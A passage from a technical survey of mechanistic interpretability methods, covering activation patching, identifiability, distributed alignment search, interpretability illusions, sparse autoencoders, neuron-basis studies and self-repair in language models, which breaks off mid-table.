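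Comparing every finding with the same analysis of a random network would remove some of these false discoveries, but Méloux and colleagues consider that a very easy test to pass. Their main point is that explanations are usually not identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different observations. They argue that the internal states and intervention results researchers collect usually fit several incompatible explanations. In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), they exhaustively searched small networks for subnetworks that computed a simple logical function. They found many that did so perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each.

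Méloux and colleagues accept that the indirect effect in a causal trace is identifiable, because the model and the intervention are fully specified and anyone can compute the result. But the effect does not identify the mechanism. For example, if restoring a state recovers 64% of the answer, one of several possible explanations is that the model recalls the birthplace at that state.

How much this matters depends on whether the rival explanations differ in important ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, different samples of inputs for the same task led to circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. If that were typical, the variety would be mostly harmless. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.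 The studies varied different things, so both results can be correct. A researcher who finds two circuits for one behaviour still has to test whether they are interchangeable.

More evidence can narrow the choice. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the outcome of an experiment as a set of explanations that all fit the evidence, and notes that recovering the underlying variables typically takes observations from several different interventions. The competing explanations must predict different results for these interventions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) state formally in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that an experiment can separate two hypotheses only if they disagree about some state that it reaches. Adding more inputs on which A and B agree therefore does not help to distinguish them.

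Méloux and colleagues also recommend reporting how uncertain an explanation is, as clinical researchers report a range for a treatment's effect. For the mislabelled detector, that would mean writing "A or B, which agree on 98% of these inputs" instead of "B".

### Who decides what the features are

All of this assumes a researcher already has a list of features. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a 2026 essay, argues that no formal method can supply one. In an example it borrows from epidemiology, the question "does obesity cause death?" is not yet definite, because there are many ways to change a person's weight and they may have different effects. In the same way, "this attention head makes the model truthful" means little until someone says what counts as truthful and what changing only truthfulness would involve. Helpfulness and helpfulness that avoids legal risk for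 the company are different variables, but they would coincide in most conversations.

To make the choice open to inspection, the essay proposes that researchers define each variable in ordinary language, have a language model label texts by that definition, check the labels by hand, and publish the whole procedure. Anyone who disagrees can then audit a hundred samples and refine the definition.

A reader objected that unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels, might avoid the subjective step. The author replied that it only moves that step, because someone still selects the data and the assumptions built into the algorithm, and judges them by whether the results look right.

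That reply is convincing but limited, because a subjective choice of variables can still be a bad one. In the bracket experiment, for example, one of two definitions of what a pair of heads checks predicted the model's behaviour better than the other. The audit is also less reliable when features are correlated. If two definitions agree on 98% of texts, a random sample of 100 will contain two disagreements on average, but none 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). An auditor would do better to search for texts on which the definitions conflict.

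### Data that separates the features

The direct remedy is a dataset in which the features vary independently. In the earlier example, this means equal numbers of inputs with both A and B, only A, only B, and neither. A researcher who mistakes a detector of A for a detector of B will then change A in half of the swaps, and the score will fall from 92% to 0.

Some experiments are now designed to separate features that occur together. In a multiple-choice question, the right answer has both a letter and a content, and either could explain why a state matters. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes the correct letter in one set of prompts and the correct content in another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) presents concepts, such as antonyms, in different prompt formats and measures whether an attention head's outputs are more alike for prompts that share a concept, regardless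 of format. A head can have a large effect in a patching experiment but score low on this measure if the information it carries depends on the format.

A balanced test set can reveal whether an image classifier has learned the intended feature or another that occurs with it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses photographs of faces. Sex predicts blond hair in 98% of the training images, but the test set of 1,000 images is balanced over both. A classifier that had learned only to recognise sex would score 98% on images like those in training and 50% on the balanced set.

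Building a balanced set from natural data requires searching through many inputs. If A without B and B without A each make up 1% of the inputs, a balanced set of 1,000 needs 250 of each, and finding them takes about 25,000 inputs. Separating more features multiplies the combinations, so ten features with two values each have 1,024, many of which may have no natural examples. Researchers can have a language model rewrite texts to change one attribute, but the essay on causal variables reports that such rewrites introduced systematic bias, and its author and colleagues had to rewrite each text twice to correct for it.

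Researchers can avoid some of this work by using a shared benchmark. The one described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) pairs each input with fixed altered versions, so that different methods are tested on the same data. But the features that its designers chose not to vary remain correlated for everyone who uses it.

Choosing examples that separate two features can also introduce new correlations. To distinguish birthplace from the look of a name, an experimenter could use Zlatan Ibrahimović, who was born in Sweden, and Scarlett Johansson, who was born in New York. If a state from the Ibrahimović prompt pushes the answer towards Sweden, it probably carries more than the look of the name. But the experiment works only if the model can produce the correct birthplace, and when a name suggests a different country, it will mostly do so for famous people. The people whose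 names don't match their birthplaces would therefore be more famous than those whose names do. Unless the experimenter also matches the two groups for fame, a state that responds to fame could be mistaken for one that responds to birthplace.

A model may also treat the exceptions differently. It could rely on the look of a name for most people and on stored facts for a few celebrities. A balanced dataset would then make stored facts seem more important than they are in ordinary use. Reporting the four combinations separately, with the frequency of each, keeps readers from mistaking the balanced average for typical behaviour.

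If two features always occurred together in a model's training data, training did not require the model to distinguish them, and a single internal state may respond to both. The training data then cannot determine which feature that state detects. Researchers can test the model on new inputs that separate the features, but the result shows how the model generalises to cases absent from its training data.

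## Features that share the same internal states

A dataset with every combination of birthplace and name lets an experimenter vary one feature without the other, but a patch still restores the whole hidden-state vector and therefore every feature it represents. For Astrid Lindgren, those features may include her birthplace, the look of her name, her profession and her fame.

An alternative is to replace only the part of the vector that represents one feature. How well this works depends on how the model arranges its features inside the vector.

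### Two features in two dimensions

Many researchers assume that a model represents a feature as a direction, so that a stronger feature moves the state further that way. Suppose a state has two dimensions. "Born in Sweden" has the direction *u* = (1, 0), and "has a Swedish-looking name" has the direction *n* = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and they are about 53 degrees apart. If *b* and *s* are the strengths of the two features, the state is

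$$h = b\,u + s\,n$$

A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction:

$$h \cdot u = b + 0.6s, \qquad h \cdot n = 0.6b + s$$

| Person | *b* | *s* | State | Birthplace reading | Name reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren | 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Zlatan Ibrahimović | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Scarlett Johansson | 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
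| Someone with neither feature | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Moving the state by 1 along the birthplace direction raises the name reading by 0.6, although nobody's name has changed.

The same overlap affects a patch along a single direction. For a direction *v* of length 1, the patch measures how far each state extends along *v* and moves the original state by the difference:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{original}} + (h_{\text{donor}} \cdot v - h_{\text{original}} \cdot v)\,v$$

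Patching along *u* from Johansson into the person with neither feature moves the state 0.6 in the direction of a Swedish birthplace, even though Johansson was not born in Sweden. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to *n*, so patching along it from Johansson has no effect. Patching along it from Ibrahimović leaves the name reading at 0 but raises the birthplace reading by only 0.64, so about a third of the effect is lost.

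This solution needs a spare dimension. If a third feature lies in the same plane, no direction in that plane is at right angles to both of the features the experimenter wants to leave alone. This may often happen, because models can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a tiny network to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. When many features were present at once, the network represented one feature per neuron and dropped the rest. When features were rarer, it fitted three of them into two dimensions or four into three. Three evenly spaced directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so moving by 1 along any of them changes the readings of the other two by −0.5. This interference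 does little harm if the three features seldom appear together.

### Learning which direction to patch

Nobody knows the feature directions of a real model in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds them by training. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the model might follow, then uses the method to search for a part of the hidden state that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables.

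One standard task gives a network four items. The answer is "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A natural algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. In the original input, A A B C, only the first pair matches, and in the donor input, D E F F, only the second pair does, so the answer to both is "no". If the researcher copies only the donor's result for the first pair into the original run, neither pair counts as a match and the answer should become "yes". Copying the donor's whole answer could not explain this change, because that answer is also "no".

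Training adjusts an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the hidden state into new coordinates without stretching it. The procedure for each pair of inputs is:

1. Rotate the hidden states from both runs.
2. Replace a fixed set of coordinates in the original state with the donor's values.
3. Rotate the result back and let the model finish its computation.
4. Compare the model's output with the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap.

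Gradient descent changes the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on held-out inputs for which the model's top answer matches the algorithm's. The coordinates that belong to no variable form a leftover subspace, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as holding activity irrelevant to the behaviour. In the original method, researchers had to try different numbers of coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this with a mask that is trained along with the rotation.

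The 2023 experiments found perfect alignments for the equality task and for lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog"). But the part of the state that represented entailment could be broken down into parts that represented the identities of the words, so a perfect score did not show that entailment was a single feature inside the network. The part that represented equality did not break down in this way.

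### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

A learned direction can also change the output in the intended way without representing anything the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. It arises when the learned direction combines a causally disconnected direction, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but hardly differs between ordinary inputs.

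Suppose the first coordinate of a state is disconnected and the second is dormant. The donor's state is (1, 0) and the original's is (−1, 0). Copying the donor's whole state changes only the first coordinate, so it has no effect. But suppose training finds the direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The donor extends 1/√2 along it and the original −1/√2, so the patch gives

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \times \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

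The patch changed the second coordinate, which was 0 in both runs, to 1. It activated a pathway that was inactive for both inputs, using a difference between the runs that does not otherwise affect the model's output.

In GPT-2 Small, an MLP expands a hidden state of 768 numbers into the activations of 3,072 neurons, then compresses them back to 768. At least 2,304 independent directions in the neuron activations therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

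Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task with sentences about John and Mary. They trained a direction to encode the order of the two names, using pairs of prompts that differed only in that order. A successful patch should make the model prefer "John" to the correct "Mary". They measured how many predictions flipped and what percentage of the original logit difference between the names the patch removed. Removing more than 100% of the logit difference reverses the model's average preference.

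| Patch at layer 8, last token | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Inside the MLP, the learned direction appeared to carry the order of the names, yet patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect. In the hidden state, about nine-tenths of the effect remained after the same removal. The attention heads known to send the position signal also wrote to the hidden-state direction, which is evidence, independent of the training procedure, that the model uses it. A hidden state is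 safer to patch because everything that earlier layers send forward at that token must pass through it, whereas the normal signal can bypass a patch inside an MLP.

The illusion also occurred with facts. For 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to make the model give one fact's answer in place of the other's, such as the city of a different landmark. Patching along this direction often worked in MLP layers where patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. The team proved that any such patch is equivalent to a rank-one change to the MLP's weights, the kind of edit that ROME makes. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed at layers where tracing finds little.

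In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the test can reject explanations that the original team would accept. They also attributed the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of distributed alignment search, is an author of both papers.

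The objection weakens the evidence from any single test. A direction can pick up a disconnected part simply because that part correlates with the feature, while the rest of the direction affects the output. Comparison with a whole-layer patch can also mislead, because a layer may carry two features whose effects cancel out. But the position experiment did not depend on one test. Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part, measured the MLP's output before and after the patch, and found an even stronger effect inside the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones. That last result makes it hard to argue that the direction revealed something the MLP had learned. The dispute is a reason to report how much of an effect survives these checks instead of labelling a direction real or illusory.

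### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation can find only features that the model represents as directions or flat subspaces. Some features may follow curves, which would justify a more flexible map from hidden states to variables. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily flexible, the method can match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

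The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

If every input has its own hidden state, a flexible enough map can in effect look up the input and assign whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can produce a state that makes the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. Their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

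Their experiments nonetheless suggest that the danger is practical. On the equality task, a nonlinear map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out data in a network with random weights. On the task about John and Mary, a nonlinear map perfectly aligned the proposed algorithm with untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the method could align the algorithm with them too.

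Linear maps were more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy on the task began to rise around training step 3,000. The linear alignment followed a similar course and came close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training.

The choice of map also affects where in the network a feature seems to be. On the equality task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three.

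### Splitting a state without labels

Distributed alignment search can find only variables that a researcher has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without a researcher specifying them first. They became popular partly because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

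A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state *x* from a large dictionary of directions:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, *f* is how strongly that feature is active, *b* is a constant and *ε* is the part of the state that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Training penalises both this error and the features' total activation, so the autoencoder represents each state with only a few features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used dictionaries for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as the hidden state had dimensions.

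They then treated the features and the errors as parts of the model and measured the indirect effect of each. With so many features, patching one at a time would take too long. They estimated the effect on a readout *m* from its gradient:

$$\text{indirect effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f} \times (f_{\text{patch}} - f_{\text{clean}})$$

If a feature falls from 2 to 0 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.3 = −0.6. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every feature at once. The estimate was accurate except in the earliest layers, where Marks and colleagues used a slower version that averages gradients at ten points between the two values.

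On subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have" after "the secretaries near the cars", a feature circuit of about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance. A neuron circuit needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. For Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding figures were 500 and 50,000. However, some nodes in the feature circuits were error terms, which can carry a lot of information that the dictionary misses. Removing the error terms in the hidden states severely disrupted the model.

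An attribution graph extends this idea to show how features produce one another on a particular prompt. Researchers replace parts of the model with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a component's output from its input. They then graph how active features contribute to later features and to the answer. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces both the MLPs and the attention in GPT-2, using separate transcoders for the parts of attention that choose which tokens to read and the part that copies information from them. Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers still need to test its connections by intervening on the original model.

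### How correlated features distort a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders don't escape the problem of features that occur together. In the earlier example, Lindgren's state was (1.6, 0.8). A dictionary with separate birthplace and name features would describe it with a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing straight at her state would need only

$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.79$$

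If everyone born in Sweden had a Swedish-looking name and nobody else did, an autoencoder could describe the two features exactly, either separately or as one combined feature. The penalty is lower for the combined feature, so training would not favour learning the two separately.

Even if the features sometimes occur apart, a large dictionary may learn separate features for the birthplace alone, the name alone and the combination. The birthplace feature would then stay inactive for Lindgren. An experimenter who switched it off would see no change in the output "Sweden" and might wrongly conclude that the model had not used her birthplace. A label based on the inputs that activate the feature would not reveal that it misses Lindgren, since everyone who activates it was born in Sweden.

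The dictionary can still separate features that are inseparable in an experiment, provided they varied in the text used to train the dictionary. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to identify professions on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the features the classifier depended on and removed those that seemed to concern gender. This improved how the classifier generalised, without any training examples that separated gender from profession. The method relies on someone recognising every relevant feature, including those such as "female nurse" that mix gender, which they want to remove, with profession, which they want to keep.

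### A test of supervised and unsupervised features

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on the same data. The tasks were naming the right person in sentences like the one about John and Mary, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

One part of the benchmark tests how well a method can locate a variable, such as the position of a name, in a hidden vector. The test patches the part of the vector that the method identifies and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if that part encodes the variable. Distributed alignment search performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the hidden vector, which interpretability researchers had long considered too mixed to be useful.

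Part of distributed alignment search's advantage is expected, because it trains on swaps like those in the test, while a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary before anyone has chosen a variable. The comparison with raw dimensions is more damaging to the autoencoder's features, because neither is trained on the task.

This does not directly contradict *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues), which counted how many units are needed to reproduce a behaviour. A behaviour might depend on 100 features without any small group of them matching the variable a researcher has in mind. But its finding that fewer features than neurons are needed may also depend on what counts as a neuron. The paper counted the raw dimensions of hidden states as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used only the neurons inside MLPs and found that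 about 100 were enough to control subject–verb agreement. By its measure, MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

### Checking what an edit changed

An edit to a hidden state can change the answer for the wrong reason, so its effect on the answer is a poor measure of whether it isolated a feature. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes two other measures. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target feature, and selectivity is how well it leaves other features unchanged.

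Their sentences were like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, should predict "locks" rather than "lock". The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of "keys". They measured both with validation probes trained on different sentences from those used to design the edits, and balanced the probes' training data so that the two nouns' numbers were independent.

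For each feature, they compared distributions by their total variation distance *d*, which for a feature with two values is just the difference in the probability of either value. If *P* is a probe's output and *P\** is the ideal result,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - d(P_{\text{after}}, P^*), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{d(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

where *m* is the largest change possible from the starting distribution. Suppose an edit is meant to make "boy" plural, and the probe afterwards gives plural a probability of 0.95. Completeness is 0.95. Meanwhile, the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The largest possible fall is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.78. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores the edit's reliability, here 0.86. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low reliability.

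The final-layer results show how hard it is to get both. The table gives the most reliable method of each kind:

| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear change to the opposite value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear change to the opposite value (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear removal of the feature (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The nonlinear edits were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer. Removing a feature worked especially badly, perhaps because every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the validation probes had never been trained on a comparable state. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, where its own editing method achieves perfect completeness and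 is mostly more reliable than three existing methods.

These scores would reveal the overlap in the two-dimensional example, since moving the state towards a Swedish birthplace also raised the name reading. But selectivity covers only features that someone has trained a probe for, so an edit with a perfect score may still have changed the person's apparent fame. The probes also make mistakes, and the one for "keys" was right 88.4% of the time.

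### How entangled features are in practice

Some researchers now think the field overestimated how much individual neurons mix unrelated features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixing occurs because neurons grow by adding related meanings. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

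Cammarata acknowledges that the figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what someone considers a single job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for one newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given short descriptions of neurons, could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

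*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it does not cover how many kinds of input can activate a neuron.

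The main disagreement is over how far these results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This limits how short a complete explanation in terms of neurons could be. inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether each neuron has one job, but plans to do so next. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts researchers test, since interpretability is largely meant to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

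Hidden states would mix features even if every neuron represented exactly one. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in every layer but only 768 dimensions in its hidden state, so at most 768 of a layer's vectors can be at right angles to one another. Restoring the hidden state would restore the sum of all the neurons' contributions, and measuring it along one neuron's vector would also pick up parts of others.

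If the 2026 findings hold, an experimenter could avoid some of this by restoring individual neurons, without training a direction or a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that selected neurons also steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

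For facts, changing one neuron at a time would probably not be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

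## Components that move together or back each other up

Even when an experimenter isolates a feature perfectly, changing one component at a time can miss parts of the model that produce the answer. Removing one of two components may have no effect because the other can do the same job, and restoring only one may have no effect because the job requires both.

### When either is enough and when it takes both

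Suppose components A and B can each be clean (1) or corrupted (0). The model answers correctly when the output is 1.

| A | B | How an experiment produces this row | Output if either is enough | Output if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Corrupt A in a clean run, or restore B in a corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Corrupt B in a clean run, or restore A in a corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
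| 0 | 0 | Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |

If either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the answer, corrupting A in a clean run changes nothing because B still produces it. Restoring A in a corrupted run would recover the answer and show that A contributes. If the model needs both components, restoring A alone recovers nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run would show that A is necessary. Causal tracing restores states, so it finds interchangeable components but can miss components that only work together.

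Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron produces "Prize" if it receives both words. Restoring the neuron's output recovers the answer, because that output already reflects both words, but restoring only the head's output or only the embedding of "Peace" has no effect. Causal tracing would therefore identify the neuron but miss the head and the embedding it depends on.

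One remedy is to run the experiment in both directions, corrupting connections between components in one and restoring them in the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two sets of results to classify the connections. A connection that matters only when corrupted is part of an "and" gate, one that matters only when restored is part of an "or" gate, and one that matters both ways contributes separately. In GPT-2 Small, the "or" gates almost always joined components with the same function, while the "and" gates joined components with different functions. The labels depend on the searches in both directions keeping about the same number of connections. If one search keeps many more, the extra connections get the wrong label.

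Restoring a component and corrupting it can still both fail to reveal its role. Suppose the output follows the majority of three components. Restoring one in a corrupted run leaves two corrupted, and corrupting one in a clean run leaves two clean, so neither experiment changes the output.

### Mueller's argument about missed causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, attributes these failures to the counterfactual theory of causation behind the experiments. In this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock caused it to break.

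Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes and each would be enough to produce it. In a language model, a neuron that promotes country names might receive signals from one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms. On a narrow set of prompts, both could be active and either could be enough to activate the country neuron, so removing one would make little difference. More varied prompts could activate one without the other, which would help distinguish their effects.

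In a second version of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. This is called preemption. The equivalent in a model is a backup component that acts only when another fails. Removing the backup alone has no effect, so a search that removes one component at a time will not find it.

Mueller adds that an outcome may not depend on the first event in a chain, even when each step depends on the one before. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, a component can affect an intermediate step without affecting the final answer. To look for such components, Mueller took a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M and measured effects on a feature in the middle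 of the circuit instead of on the predicted token. This revealed earlier features that the original circuit had left out, such as detectors of numbers and of lists of numbers.

Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components on the grounds that there are so many combinations to test. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would bias the whole picture. Mueller largely accepts that the effects of several causes in a network usually add up, so each is measurable, and acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But researchers often discard effects below a threshold, which can remove components with small individual effects and a large combined one.

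Hochman and colleagues later found interchangeable sets of layers for most facts. These sets come close to the missing example, provided the model uses them in ordinary runs.

### Self-repair after damage

Preemption was already familiar from GPT-2 Small's circuit for sentences about John and Mary. Researchers who mapped the circuit in 2022 found that when they removed the name movers, the heads that copy the answer, other heads took over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

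McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the 2023 paper's estimate that it replaces about 70% of the removed component's contribution. Removing a component that adds 1 to a logit would then lower the logit by only about 0.3, which understates the component's effect but is still detectable.

Some of the repair comes from heads that normally lower the answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logits of names they attend to. When the name movers are missing, these heads attend less to the answer and so lower its logit less. They accounted for 39% of the self-repair in this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in models of other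 sizes and families, but the repair was imperfect.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that restoring a component and corrupting it measure different quantities:

$$\text{effect of corrupting} = \text{effect of restoring} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model receives the clean input instead of the corrupted one. For one name mover head in GPT-2 Small, restoring its output in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting its output in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth largest effect. The interaction was 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

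Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked among the 26 most important heads when heads were corrupted, but only one did when heads were restored, because their information is of little use unless later heads also have clean inputs. An experimenter who only restored heads would have missed most of this part of the circuit.

How much the two measures disagree depends on the prompts. Their rank correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the same two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

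The study also found that some backup heads contribute all along, which complicates the usual account of them. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Others become important only after damage, such as one head whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the name movers.

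The direction of a component's effect can even change depending on which other components are corrupted. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong one when it is corrupted.

### What single patches cannot reach

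All these cases require predicting the effect of changing two components, often from measurements of changing each one separately. Kadu and colleagues work out when those measurements are enough.

Let *a* and *b* be single numbers that summarize the outputs of an upstream component A and a downstream component B. Suppose A determines B's output according to *b = ma + c*, and *a* equals *a*₀ before any patch. When we patch A, the model recomputes B, so the pair (*a*, *b*) stays on the line *b = ma + c*. Patching B doesn't change *a*, so the pair stays on the line *a = a*₀. A single patch can therefore only produce pairs on these two lines.

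The product (*a − a*₀)(*b − ma − c*) is zero on both lines. Adding any multiple of it to a hypothesis about the readout therefore leaves every single-patch prediction unchanged. With *a*₀ = 0, *m* = 1 and *c* = 0, the product is *a*(*b − a*), and two mechanisms that differ by this term predict the following:

| Patch | *a* | *b* | *a + b* | *a + b + a*(*b − a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
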